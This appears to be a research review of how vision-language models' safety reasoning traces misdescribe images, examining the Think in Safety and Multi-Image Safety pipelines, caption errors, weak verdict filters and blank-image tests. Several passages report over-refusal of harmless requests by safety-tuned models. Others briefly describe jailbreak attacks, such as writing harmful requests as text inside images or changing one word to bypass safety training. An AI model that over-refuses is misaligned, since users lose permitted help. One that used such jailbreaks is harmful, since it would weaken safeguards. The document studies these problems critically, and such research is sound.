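# Hallucinated image content in the safety reasoning of vision-language models

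## What a safety reasoning trace is and how it can misdescribe an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about camera recordings. Users can make harmful requests in text or in an image, so developers train the models to refuse some requests. From early 2025, several research groups have trained models to write out their reasoning about safety before deciding whether to refuse. This reasoning usually includes statements about the image, some of which are false.

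### From an image to a sentence

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common design for a vision-language model. A vision encoder, already trained on images, turns the image into lists of numbers that represent its features. A smaller interface, sometimes a single projection layer, converts those numbers into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted image and the user's text and writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

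This design does not ensure that what the model writes about an image is based on the image. The language model has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which, so after "white powder on the counter, next to" the word "scale" is a plausible continuation whether or not the picture contains one. In their review of earlier work in *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) say that false statements about images most commonly occur because models attend too little to the picture and expectations learned from text override it.

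Adding vision also damages a language model's existing safety training. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared the language model Vicuna-v1.5-7B with LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a vision-language model built on it, on text-only prompts. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, and LLaVA failed to refuse 26.5 per cent.

### Why bare refusals were not enough

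Zong and colleagues responded with VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images and about 3,000 request-response pairs that GPT-4V generated. Developers use it for supervised fine-tuning, further training that teaches a model to reproduce example outputs. Fine-tuning on it worked in a narrow sense, reducing the success rate of several attacks to close to zero.

VLGuard's responses to unsafe inputs are mostly short refusals that open with "I'm sorry". In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on these responses refused nearly half of a set of harmless requests, even when the accompanying picture was plain white. They then kept VLGuard's unsafe images and requests but had a larger model replace each refusal with a brief analysis of why the input was unsafe, followed by a safe reply.

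Ding and colleagues tested the result on MSSBench, which pairs the same request with different images, so that only the image determines whether the situation is safe. With the new labels, Qwen2-VL-7B handled 91 per cent of the safe situations correctly, up from 64 per cent with the old ones. Its accuracy on the unsafe situations dropped from 62 to 23 per cent. They argue that the model had reached 62 per cent by refusing indiscriminately, without recognising danger. On that reading, the short analyses removed much of the over-refusal, but the model remained poor at spotting danger in an image.

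Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Safety*, had another reason to include reasoning in the training data. Some newer models reason at length before they answer, and fine-tuning them on brief replies tends to erode that ability. Lou and colleagues built a dataset with reasoning and trained models on it and on a copy with the reasoning removed. On FigStep, an attack that writes the harmful request into the image as text, one of their two models gave harmful answers in 12.2 per cent of cases when trained with the reasoning and 28.6 per cent when trained without it. But on another benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, both models did somewhat better when trained on the answers alone.

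### What a trace looks like and how developers make one

A safety reasoning trace, or rationale, is the text a model writes before or with its verdict to explain why an image and its accompanying text are safe or unsafe. The verdict is the model's final decision, which is either a safe/unsafe label, a refusal or a compliant answer. Traces may come from general assistants or from safety guards, which are models that classify content as harmful or benign.

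*MSR-Align* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a short sample trace for a street scene and an instruction asking the model to describe everything about a person in it. According to the trace, the instruction seeks detailed personal information, the person is visible in a public setting, and Rule 2 of a privacy policy prohibits unsolicited profiling. The trace ends with a refusal. Xia and colleagues divide such traces into three parts: the relevant elements of the image, the rule that applies, and the justification of the decision. Of the sample's four sentences, only the one about the public setting can describe the image correctly or incorrectly.

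Developers rarely write traces by hand. The usual production line runs as follows.

1. Collect pairs of an image and a request, often from existing safety datasets.
2. Have a strong model, the teacher, write a trace and a verdict for each pair. Some teachers receive the image itself; others process only text and work from a caption.
3. Filter the output, using human reviewers, a judge model (a model that scores or filters the output of another model), or both.
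4. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on what remains.

In the fourth step the student learns to predict the teacher's text token by token. If $I$ is the image, $x$ the request and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the trace followed by those of the verdict, training minimises

$$
L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).
$$

The image appears in this formula only as an input. No term measures whether the teacher's sentence accurately describes the image, so a false sentence counts as a target in the same way as a true one. Since a trace typically has many more tokens than a verdict, most of the terms in the sum come from the trace.

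Besides VLGuard, two datasets supply much of the raw material. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built SPA-VL automatically from web images. Each of its 100,788 samples has a question, an image, a preferred response and a rejected one. BeaverTails-V, from *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 20 kinds of harm. It records separately which of two responses is more helpful and which is safer, and grades the severity of unsafe ones. Its training split held 27,390 samples when *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) drew on it, and *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes training on it. Both datasets provide responses and preferences between them but no safety reasoning, which has to come from a teacher model.

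To test how much the images in such datasets matter, Ji and colleagues also gave models the harmful requests with and without their pictures and counted unsafe responses. For Qwen2-VL-7B, adding the picture raised the rate from 4.0 to 10.8 per cent on SPA-VL and from 3.6 to 27.6 per cent on BeaverTails-V. They conclude that images in the earlier datasets contribute little to the harm. But the difference between the datasets nearly disappears with the other model they tested, LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the picture added 18.8 points on SPA-VL and 21.6 on BeaverTails-V. The test also measures how readily a model gives unsafe responses, which is not quite the same as whether a correct safety judgment requires the picture. Still, if the request alone is often enough to judge safety, a teacher can reach the right verdict while getting the image wrong.

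### Types of visual hallucination

Consider an invented example. A photograph shows flour spilled on a kitchen counter. A torn paper bag printed with the word FLOUR lies beside it, and a child stands in the doorway. The user asks how to pack this into small bags for a school fair. A model writes:

> The image shows white powder on a counter beside a digital scale and two syringes. The user wants to divide the powder into small bags and hand them out at a school. This matches the preparation of drugs for sale to minors, so I must refuse.

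The photograph contains no scale or syringes. A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support, whether it concerns an object, an attribute, a relation or a piece of text. Statements that the image supports are called grounded, as are whole traces and judgments that it supports. To check a trace, researchers often break it into atomic facts, the smallest statements they can compare with the image individually, such as "there is a scale on the counter".

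The scale and the syringes are invented entities, which Bai and colleagues class as category hallucinations. A wrong attribute gives a real object a property it lacks, as would happen if the trace described the paper bag as clear plastic. A wrong relation connects real things in a way the picture does not show, such as the child scooping up the powder. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) and *HalluScope* (2026) add a separate label for misread text, such as FLOUR read as FLUORIDE. Misread text matters especially in safety work because attacks such as FigStep put the entire harmful request into the text in the image.

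Researchers classify and count hallucinations differently, which makes rates hard to compare across studies. Bai and colleagues treat a wrong count as an attribute error, whereas Mickus and colleagues give miscounting its own label. *HalLoc* (2025) counts a nonexistent object as one error, regardless of the properties attributed to it. If an image shows no syringes, a method that checks every atomic fact could count several errors in "two used syringes beside the scale".

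Claims about intent are even harder to judge. Mickus and colleagues mark any factual claim that the image cannot verify as a hallucination, but exempt expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discard subjective judgments and hypothetical statements before checking anything. Sentences like "The user is preparing drugs for sale", which are common in safety traces, could count as errors under the first policy and be excluded under the second.

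### Neighbouring failures

A trace can also fail by leaving something out. If the trace had mentioned white powder but not the bag labeled FLOUR, every statement in it would be true, and it would get a perfect score on any measure based on the share of true statements. Yet it would lack the one detail that identifies the powder. Bai and colleagues note that studies of object hallucination mostly set coverage aside, partly because human judges mind a missing object less than a false one. That priority suits captions better than safety reasoning, because the missing object may be a weapon.

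A trace can also describe the image correctly but be wrong about whether or why it is harmful. Wang and colleagues call this safety attribution hallucination and divide it into over-flagging (finding harm in benign content), under-flagging (missing harm that is there) and mis-attribution (calling harmful content harmful for the wrong reason, for instance by naming the wrong target).

Causal faithfulness concerns whether the written reasoning produced the verdict. The terms are easy to confuse, since Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" for what is called "grounded" above. They also point out that a model can reach an answer directly from its internal representations and add the written chain afterward as a justification. In the kitchen case, the words "small bags" and "school" might have been enough to trigger the refusal, and the syringes might have played no part.

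Lou and colleagues found some evidence that a model's answer does not always follow from its reasoning. When they ran FigStep on the model QVQ-Preview, 46.6 per cent of cases had a safe thought process but an unsafe answer. This does not test whether the reasoning caused the answer. The two may not have contradicted each other, because a thought process could count as safe without arguing for a refusal.

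### Why a right verdict does not vouch for the trace

The right verdict for the flour photograph is to help. A trace can be grounded or ungrounded whether its verdict is right or wrong, so four combinations are possible. The four traces below are invented examples.

| | Right verdict (help) | Wrong verdict (refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded trace** | Flour has spilled from a torn paper bag. Packing it for a school fair is harmless. | White powder lies on a counter, and the user wants small bags of it for a school. This looks like drug dealing. |
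| **Ungrounded trace** | Flour lies beside a tray of cupcakes and a bake-sale sign. Packing it for a school fair is harmless. | White powder lies beside a digital scale and two syringes. This looks like drug dealing. |

A model can answer correctly after misdescribing an image, or incorrectly after describing it accurately. Uppaal and colleagues show both cases on general visual questions, though not on safety. Wang and colleagues report that safety guards also often reach correct verdicts with ungrounded rationales.

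If a developer filters the teacher's output by keeping only the traces whose verdicts match the known labels, the filter removes the trace with the syringes, because its verdict is wrong. It keeps the trace with the cupcakes, which the student then learns to reproduce. The filter wouldn't reliably catch the syringes either. If the user had asked how to sell the powder to pupils as cocaine, refusal would be the right verdict, and the same invented scale and syringes would enter the training set.

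How much a verdict-only filter helps depends on how strongly false descriptions go with wrong verdicts. Let $q$ be the share of ungrounded traces before filtering, $a$ the chance that an ungrounded trace has the right verdict, and $b$ the same chance for a grounded one. After filtering, the ungrounded share is

$$
\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}.
$$

If $a$ equals $b$, the filter leaves the share unchanged. With made-up values of $q = 0.30$, $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.95$, the share falls only from 30 to 29 per cent.

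There is reason to expect $a$ and $b$ to be close, because teachers often receive strong hints about the answer. When Ding and colleagues relabelled VLGuard, they asked the teacher to explain why an input was unsafe. Xia and colleagues give the teacher a risk category and the matching policy along with each image and request. A teacher given such hints can produce the expected verdict even when it describes the image badly, so a filter that checks only verdicts removes very little.

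## Think in Safety: traces written from captions by a model that cannot see

Lou and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write the reasoning in their dataset, Think in Safety (TiS). R1, released in January 2025, reasons at length before it answers, but it processes only text, so another model first had to caption each picture.

Lou and colleagues explain why they did not use a teacher model that accepts images. In their judgment, ordinary vision-language models often struggle to produce coherent reasoning. Vision-language models trained to reason at length are more coherent but tend to lose their safety training. Proprietary models have safeguards that block access to their reasoning, especially on safety questions.

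Lou and colleagues' own tests support the point about lost safety training. They compared nine reasoning models with the models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models gave harmful answers to jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's safety training) about ten percentage points more often. But these objections all concern a teacher's reasoning, not how well it perceives a picture. R1 gave Lou and colleagues long, readable reasoning, but it cannot see images and relies on captions for every visual fact.

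### From image to training example

Lou and colleagues first collected images and requests from VLGuard and SPA-VL, keeping a subset that covers twelve categories of harm about evenly. They also kept VLGuard's paired examples, in which one image appears with both a safe and an unsafe question. Each example also needed a reference answer. For SPA-VL they used the response marked as preferred, but some of these were still risky, so they screened the answers and rewrote the unsafe ones.

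Next, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open vision-language model, captioned every image. The full prompt was "Please provide a detailed description of this image." Because the prompt left out the user's request, the model could not tailor its captions to the details that mattered for the safety decision. Lou and colleagues say a captioner this strong keeps the loss of meaning acceptable for safety purposes, but they report no measurement of that loss.

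In the third step, R1 received the caption, the request and two sets of instructions. One set defines which requests to allow, refuse or answer with care. The other gives rules for the relevant category of harm. The privacy rule, for example, permits education about data protection and forbids methods for accessing private data without consent. Lou and colleagues say they also gave R1 the reference answer, but their published prompt has no field for it. If R1 did receive it, it was justifying a decision already made. The prompt stated that a caption describes the image, added "suppose you saw this picture", and encouraged phrases such as "let me think".

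In the last step, DeepSeek-V3, another text-only model, filtered and edited the traces. It compared each trace with the reference answer and discarded the trace if one refused and the other did not. It then cut headings and any final response from the remaining traces, left the "let me think" phrases in place, and replaced mentions of "caption" with "image". Human annotators helped to assess quality, but Lou and colleagues do not list the annotators' criteria. The automatic filter had no access to the image, the caption or the request, so it could not have caught a false statement about the picture unless that statement changed whether the trace refused.

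Lou and colleagues report that the resulting dataset has 4,394 examples, but the categories they list add up to only 3,417 (2,440 harmful and 977 safe). The difference is exactly 977, so the published total may count the safe examples twice.

### How a caption error becomes a statement about the image

The earlier flour photograph shows a torn bag labelled FLOUR and a child in the doorway, and the request that comes with it is about small bags for a school fair. The table follows an invented caption for this photograph through the last three steps.

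| Stage | Text | Compared with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | White powder covers part of a kitchen counter beside a torn paper bag and a digital scale. A child stands in the doorway. | There is no scale, and the caption omits the word FLOUR. |
| R1's trace | Let me think. The caption includes a digital scale and gives no name for the powder. It must be icing sugar for the cake stall, so I can help. | Both statements about the caption are true. The icing sugar is a guess. |
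| Trace after V3's edit | Let me think. The image includes a digital scale and gives no name for the powder. It must be icing sugar for the cake stall, so I can help. | Both statements about the image are false, and so is the guess. |

The scale was a mistake in the caption, which R1 could not check against the image. The caption also left out the label that identifies the powder in the photograph, so R1 had to infer what the powder was from the request. The school fair made icing sugar a reasonable inference, but a request that sounded less innocent might have led R1 to cocaine. R1 could also add details that were not in the caption. A model that has to write as if it had seen the picture may well add that the child is reaching for the powder.

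V3's edit then introduces an error of its own by turning a gap in R1's information into a claim about what the photograph lacks. "The caption gives no name for the powder" was correct, and changing one word made it false. Lou and colleagues had a sensible reason for the rule. The student receives a picture and no caption, so it would make no sense for it to imitate a trace that says "according to the caption". But the rule also removes the only sign that the teacher was working from a caption rather than the picture.

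The edited trace would pass the filter, since its decision to help matches the reference answer. VLGuard's paired examples could make this worse. If both questions about an image share one caption, as the pipeline suggests, an invented scale can enter two traces, one supporting a helpful answer and one supporting a refusal.

All of this follows from the published prompts and rules, but Lou and colleagues give no figures for how often it happens.

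### The same recipe in mathematics

Other groups have given captions to a text-only reasoner to teach vision-language models to solve general problems, many of them in mathematics. Comparing their work with TiS shows why the TiS filter is weak. In *OpenVLThinker* (2025), a small captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, described the images, and a smaller version of R1 wrote four chains of reasoning per question. The team kept the shortest chain that reached the correct final answer. This left few usable examples from a set of geometry problems and more from a simpler set of word problems with tables. The paper suggests that information lost in captioning may be part of the reason.

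In geometry, a caption that gets an angle wrong will usually lead to a wrong number, and the answer check removes the trace. A safety filter checks only whether the trace refuses, and with just two possible outcomes, an ungrounded trace can easily pass. Suppose again that 30 per cent of traces are ungrounded. If they reach the right answer 20 per cent of the time and grounded traces 80 per cent of the time, as might happen in hard geometry, the earlier formula shows that filtering cuts the ungrounded share to about 10 per cent. In the earlier safety example, filtering cut it only to 29 per cent. Even in geometry, an answer check misses errors that don't affect the answer.

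Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, used a pipeline very similar to the one behind TiS. GPT-4o captioned the images, R1 reasoned from the captions, and a third model rewrote the traces to remove phrases such as references to the caption. An automatic verifier then compared each final answer with the known one. They took two precautions that TiS lacks. For some datasets, they supplemented the captions with reliable information, such as the instructions a program had used to draw the picture. They also excluded one geometry dataset from the fine-tuning split because of "persistent hallucination issues during captioning", which shows that the problem occurred in this pipeline, at least with diagrams.

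Captions from a strong model can preserve a good deal of an image's content. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a test in which a text-only reasoner answered questions about images from captions alone. It answered more than 75 per cent correctly with captions from the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the larger of which also captioned the TiS images. The result is encouraging for the general method, but the questions had checkable answers, and we cannot tell from the result how many of the remaining errors began in the captions. The same paper warns against replacing images with captions during training, because the vision encoder then learns nothing. That warning does not apply directly to TiS, whose students do receive the image, but they learn to reproduce text written by a model that could not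 see it.

### What happens when a caption replaces the image

Before building TiS, Lou and colleagues measured the safety of eight existing models, then replaced each image with a caption from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and measured it again. They used two jailbreak benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreaKV, which are scored by attack success rate, the percentage of cases in which the model produces harmful output, so lower is better. They also used SIUO, which has 167 cases in which the image and the text are harmless separately but unsafe together. A higher SIUO score is better.

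| Model | MM-SafetyBench (lower is safer), image → caption | JailBreaKV (lower is safer), image → caption | SIUO (higher is safer), image → caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.49 → 48.21 | 12.50 → 6.79 | 29.94 → 38.10 |
| R1-Onevision | 79.57 → 65.02 | 32.14 → 23.21 | 17.31 → 23.35 |
| Kimi-VL | 47.74 → 57.56 | 22.50 → 19.29 | 25.00 → 25.00 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 61.49 → 55.71 | 33.93 → 29.64 | 35.93 → 29.34 |
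| Llama 3.2-Vision-11B | 38.45 → 58.52 | 5.71 → 44.29 | 37.13 → 22.50 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 72.26 → 60.06 | 33.57 → 40.36 | 26.95 → 28.14 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 59.64 → 48.57 | 15.00 → 9.64 | 28.14 → 27.55 |
| MM-Eureka | 60.12 → 50.24 | 11.79 → 10.71 | 28.14 → 31.14 |

On each jailbreak benchmark, six of the eight models became safer. Lou and colleagues conclude that models identify harmful intent more easily in text alone than in text and image together, and they name the Llama models as the exception. (Kimi-VL also became less safe on MM-SafetyBench.)

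Their conclusion fits how these attacks work. A typical MM-SafetyBench picture has a phrase at the bottom that names a harmful activity, and the user asks only for the steps of "this activity". A caption that copies the phrase moves the harmful words into the text, where a safety-trained model is more likely to detect them. This also favours a text-only teacher, since harm may be easier to spot in a caption than in the picture.

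The experiment provides much less evidence about whether models rely on the image. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attack success rate fell from 66.49 to 48.21, the model still had information from the picture in words. Testing whether that information matters would require removing it altogether or swapping in the caption of a different picture, and Lou and colleagues did neither. The lower attack success rate is also ambiguous, because if the caption left out the harmful phrase, the model may have given a harmless reply simply because it did not know what "this activity" was.

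Llama's results are the hardest to explain. On the 280-prompt version of JailBreaKV used here, its harmful outputs rose from 16 to 124. Its refusals may have depended partly on the presence of an image, whatever the image showed, or the captions may have left out whatever triggered the refusals. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

SIUO is a better test of whether captions contain what a safety judgment needs, because neither the image nor the text is enough by itself. Four models improved on it, three got worse and one stayed the same. The small differences mean little, since InternVL2.5-8B's drop amounts to a single case and Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) state in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* that their results come from a single run.

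*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for ECSO, a defence that converts images into text while a model is in use. Applied to Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, ECSO raised the average safety score on three jailbreak tests from 90.6 to 94.5, but the SIUO score barely changed, from 89.9 to 89.8. On this evidence, captions help mostly where one input already contains the harm. The safety guard U-CoT+ also reasons over a text description of the image, so the limits of captions matter beyond training data.

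### Results after fine-tuning

Lou and colleagues fine-tuned two student models, R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT, on TiS, and both became much safer. On FigStep, R1-Onevision's attack success rate fell from 72.2 to 15.8 per cent and LLaVA-CoT's from 84.8 to 12.2. On JailBreaKV, both rates fell to zero. SIUO scores rose from 17.3 to 71.3 for R1-Onevision and from 27.0 to 74.9 for LLaVA-CoT. Most of the SIUO gain did not require the traces, since students trained on the answers alone reached 63.5 and 67.7.

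MSSBench uses paired images, so it comes closest to testing whether the students' decisions depend on the picture. A model that always helps or always refuses scores about 50. Training on TiS raised R1-Onevision from 48.9 to 66.3 and LLaVA-CoT from 51.7 to 59.2, while training on answers alone raised them to 63.9 and 54.0. So the students learned to make some use of the image, and the traces seem to have helped a little, even though the teacher that wrote them could not see it. According to the paper's checklist, Lou and colleagues scored these responses by hand themselves.

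These scores do not show whether the students describe the image correctly. Lou and colleagues assessed the students' reasoning separately from their answers, but only for safety. After training, R1-Onevision still gave unsafe answers in 15.8 per cent of FigStep cases, and nearly all of these (15.6 points) followed reasoning that counted as safe. Before training, it gave unsafe answers in 72.2 per cent of cases, of which 29.4 points followed safe reasoning. This pattern could arise if the model misread the harmful text in the picture, because its reasoning would then contain nothing harmful and give it no reason to refuse. It could also arise if the model read the text correctly but judged it too leniently. Lou and colleagues say that on MM-SafetyBench, long reasoning sometimes led the model to class an input as neutral.

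Nobody has published a comparison of the TiS traces with the images, so it is unknown how well the traces are grounded in them. Lou and colleagues did not count false visual statements in the captions, the training traces or the students' outputs, and none of their five benchmarks measures hallucination.

One sample output in Think in Safety shows a student model copying a reference to something only its teacher was given. A user asks for a slogan to advertise a live broadcast in which he will eat a large number of burgers within 24 hours. The reasoning from LLaVA-CoT, trained on TiS, calls the request dangerous "under the safety regulations". R1, the teacher, had safety regulations in its prompt when it wrote the training traces, but the training examples give the student only an image and a question. The output also says that the image "explicitly highlights the absurdity of the situation",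 which is an opinion phrased as an observation. If students pick up references to rules they never received, they could also pick up references to objects that aren't in the image, though one example can't show that they do.

Later work found that training on TiS can make a model oversensitive, a problem that Lou and colleagues' main results do not make clear. Rong and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on TiS as a baseline for their own method. Its average score on the three jailbreak tests rose from 90.6 to 97.9, but its refusal rate on MOSSBench, which measures oversensitivity, rose from 27.0 to 68.7 per cent. Training on VLGuard instead gave a refusal rate of 98.3 per cent. Traces that wrongly describe harmless pictures as dangerous might be part of the reason, but so might the make-up of the dataset. By the category counts, about 71 per cent of TiS examples are harmful, and a model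 could learn from that proportion alone that refusing is usually right.

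## The Multi-Image Safety study: traces from a model that sees the image, and a test with blank images

A teacher that accepts images needs no captions, so it avoids the errors that captions introduce. Ding and colleagues used such a teacher, InternVL2.5-78B, to write safety traces for two datasets. The traces replaced the plain refusals in VLGuard and served as labels for a new dataset, Multi-Image Safety (MIS), in which every request comes with two images. They also gave blank images to models trained on VLGuard's plain refusals, to see whether they would still refuse.

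### Relabelling VLGuard

InternVL2.5-78B generated the short analyses that replaced the refusals in VLGuard's 2,000 unsafe examples. It was prompted to use a natural conversational style and not to give general steps or tips that might answer the question. The 1,000 safe examples kept their original responses. Ding and colleagues call the relabelled set VLGuard-R.

Their first reason for relabelling was that training on the plain refusals damaged ordinary abilities. After that training, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the multi-image part of MMT-Bench, a general test unrelated to safety, fell from 62.90 to 45.79 per cent. Most of the failed responses opened with "I'm sorry". With the new labels, accuracy fell only to 61.75 per cent.

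### How Ding and colleagues built MIS

In the hardest MIS examples, each picture is harmless on its own, and the danger comes from combining them. For instance, one picture shows a camera, the other shows a bedroom, and the question connects them in a way that suggests illegal surveillance. The pipeline has four steps.

1. InternVL2.5-78B and Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, extract unsafe elements from the images and questions in seven existing safety datasets, including SPA-VL and MM-SafetyBench.
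2. Qwen2.5-72B writes a harmful question about two objects. It then replaces their names with phrases such as "object in the first image" and softens openly dangerous wording.
3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator, draws one picture per object. InternVL2.5-78B compares the pictures with the object names and the question, and rewrites the drawing instructions for a second round if they do not match.
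4. Human experts and GPT-4o remove pairs of text and images that carry no risk, make no sense or duplicate others. GPT-4o then sorts the remaining pairs by whether the text alone still shows dangerous intent.

Ding and colleagues put the pairs with neutral text into the test set, which has 1,675 cases with openly harmful pictures (MIS-easy) and 510 with harmless ones (MIS-hard). For another subset of 100 cases, MIS-real, they replaced the synthetic pictures with images retrieved from an existing collection. They used the pairs whose text still showed dangerous intent for the training set of about 4,000 examples.

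This division makes the training set less useful for teaching a model to examine images. Because the training questions already signal danger, a model can often reach the expected verdict without using the images. It has to examine them during testing, when the questions provide few clues.

### What the teacher knew, and what the filter covered

InternVL2.5-78B wrote the MIS traces from the two pictures and the question. The prompt called the question harmful and asked for the reasoning behind that judgment, much as the VLGuard-R prompt did. The published prompt has no field for the names of the two objects, though the same model had received those names in step 3, when it checked the pictures.

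So the teacher had to work out the contents of the pictures for itself, though the question could help considerably. The rewriting rules change "gun" to "tools in the image" and "drug" to "pills in the image", which narrows what the teacher should expect to find.

Withholding the names was probably a good choice, because image generators do not always draw what they are asked to. InternVL2.5-78B was also instructed in step 3 not to be "overly strict" about small mismatches. Suppose the generator was asked for a digital scale and drew something more like a kitchen radio. A teacher given the name might simply write "scale". Without the name, the teacher has a better chance of describing the radio, though it also has to explain why the question is harmful, which would be easier if the object were a scale.

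Step 4 filtered the pairs of text and images. The GPT-4o prompt published for that step contains only the question, so the filter could not have caught a false description of a picture. Ding and colleagues describe no check of the traces by a person or a judge model in their appendices or on their project page. Even the verdict filter from Think in Safety would have helped little, since the teacher already knew which decision to reach.

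Ding and colleagues could have done a more useful check. Each synthetic picture was meant to show a particular object, so they could have searched each trace for the names of the two objects and examined the mismatches by hand. Some mismatches would come from errors in the pictures and others from errors in the traces. Without such a check, nobody knows how many false statements about the pictures the 4,000 traces contain.

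### MSSBench: one request, two situations

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MSSBench, a benchmark built from activities that are safe in one setting and dangerous in another, such as swinging a baseball bat on a playing field or inside a shop. GPT-4o proposed activities that were safe in an existing photograph, and for each one a second situation in which it would be unsafe. Pictures of the second situation came from a web search, and three researchers checked the results. The benchmark has 1,960 request-image pairs, half of them safe. Ding and colleagues used only the chat portion, which leaves out the tasks for household robots.

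GPT-4o also scores the responses, counting refusals and warnings as cautious. Answers that ignore the risk count as not cautious, as do failures to answer for unrelated reasons, such as "I did not see a bike in the image". Cautious responses are correct for the unsafe picture and incorrect for the safe one.

Under these rules, a bare refusal earns full credit on an unsafe picture even if the model hasn't identified the danger, and a helpful answer that adds a warning loses credit on a safe picture. Lou and colleagues had people score their students' responses because of the second problem.

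Before any special training, the models Zhou and colleagues tested mostly answered regardless of the picture. GPT-4o was correct in 98.8 per cent of safe chat cases and 19.8 per cent of unsafe ones. When they asked it explicitly whether the intended activity was safe in the pictured situation, it was correct in 88.5 per cent of safe cases and 94.6 per cent of unsafe ones. Reasoning about safety made GPT-4o far better at noticing danger but somewhat more likely to see danger where there was none.

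Zhou and colleagues' results also give some reason to have models describe the picture first. A small DeepSeek vision-language model judged 73.8 per cent of chat cases correctly. Its accuracy rose to 82.1 per cent when it also had its own one-sentence caption, and to 85.2 per cent with a human-written caption. Some open models mentioned a dangerous detail when captioning but ignored it when they judged safety without a caption. The further gain from human captions suggests that mistakes and omissions in a model's own captions lower its accuracy, although the people writing the captions made sure to include the detail that decided each case.

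### The blank-image test

Ding and colleagues suspected that VLGuard's plain refusals had taught models to associate pictures in general with refusing. They tested two models trained on VLGuard with its original labels. They presented each safe request from MSSBench with its original picture, with a plain white picture and with no picture.

| Model | Measure | Original picture | White picture | Text only |
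|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Refusals (%) | 32.57 | 42.15 | 17.62 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Accuracy (%) | 64.37 | 59.33 | 80.46 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Refusals (%) | 42.50 | 48.65 | 37.95 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Accuracy (%) | 63.33 | 62.86 | 70.80 |

All of these requests are safe, so every refusal is a mistake. Adding a white picture to the text raised Qwen's refusal rate by 24.5 percentage points and InternVL's by 10.7. A white picture shows nothing dangerous, which supports Ding and colleagues' view that the mere presence of a picture prompts some of the refusals.

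But the text also accounts for many of the refusals. InternVL refused 37.95 per cent of the requests when given no picture, nearly as many as with the original picture. A better explanation for these refusals may be the one in *Safety Mirage* (2025), whose conclusion traces over-refusal to "spurious correlations between superficial textual patterns and safety labels". A model that has linked certain words with refusal can refuse a harmless request whatever the picture shows.

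The attacks in *Safety Mirage* support the same conclusion, since changing a single word was enough to get past the safety training of fine-tuned models.

The refusal figures also need care because Ding and colleagues do not define the refusal rate for this test. In four of the six conditions, refusals and accuracy add up to more than 100 per cent, so some responses must count as both refused and correct. This may be because a reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't see a bike" looks like a refusal, but MSSBench's rules do not treat it as cautious. Such a reply would be sensible when the picture is white. Accuracy avoids this problem, and InternVL's accuracy was almost the same with the original picture and the white one.

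Ding and colleagues do not give results with white pictures for the models before fine-tuning, and they did not replace the pictures in the unsafe half of MSSBench. The second test matters more, because it would show how often a model that warned correctly still gives the warning when the picture no longer shows the danger that is supposed to justify it.

The Multi-Image Safety study also did not run the blank-image test on a model trained with reasoning labels, whether from VLGuard-R or from MIS. The result is therefore evidence about training on plain refusals, and does not show whether students trained on reasoning traces make the same mistake.

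Running the test on those students would also show whether a student that has learned to begin with "The image shows" goes on to describe objects in a blank picture. *MIRAGE* (2026), which is unrelated to Ding and colleagues' similarly named training method, measures how often models answer as if they had seen an image when none was supplied. Nearly all the models did this more often when instructed to base their statements on visual evidence. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses a broader set of inputs, with blank pictures, wrong pictures from the same domain and pictures from unrelated domains. It also compares its two automatic judges with human labels and finds that both overestimate the problem.

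### What the reasoning labels changed

Training InternVL2.5-8B with plain refusals gave 63.33 per cent accuracy on MSSBench's safe cases and 60.33 per cent on its unsafe ones. Training it with reasoning labels gave 88.33 and 35.44 per cent. The averages are almost identical, at 61.8 and 61.9 per cent.

These scores do not quite fit Ding and colleagues' view that the model trained on plain refusals was refusing indiscriminately. A model that ignored the picture would be cautious equally often in both halves, so its two accuracies would add up to 100. If $A_s$ and $A_u$ are the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, the difference the picture makes to the rate of cautious responses is

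$$
g = A_u - (100 - A_s) = A_s + A_u - 100.
$$

A model that takes no account of the picture has $g = 0$. The table works this out from the published accuracies.

| Model | Training labels | Cautious, unsafe picture (%) | Cautious, safe picture (%) | $g$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | None | 3.00 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | VLGuard | 60.33 | 36.67 | 23.66 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | VLGuard-R | 35.44 | 11.67 | 23.77 |
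| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 4.98 | 0.77 | 4.21 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | VLGuard | 62.07 | 35.63 | 26.44 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | VLGuard-R | 22.99 | 8.81 | 14.18 |
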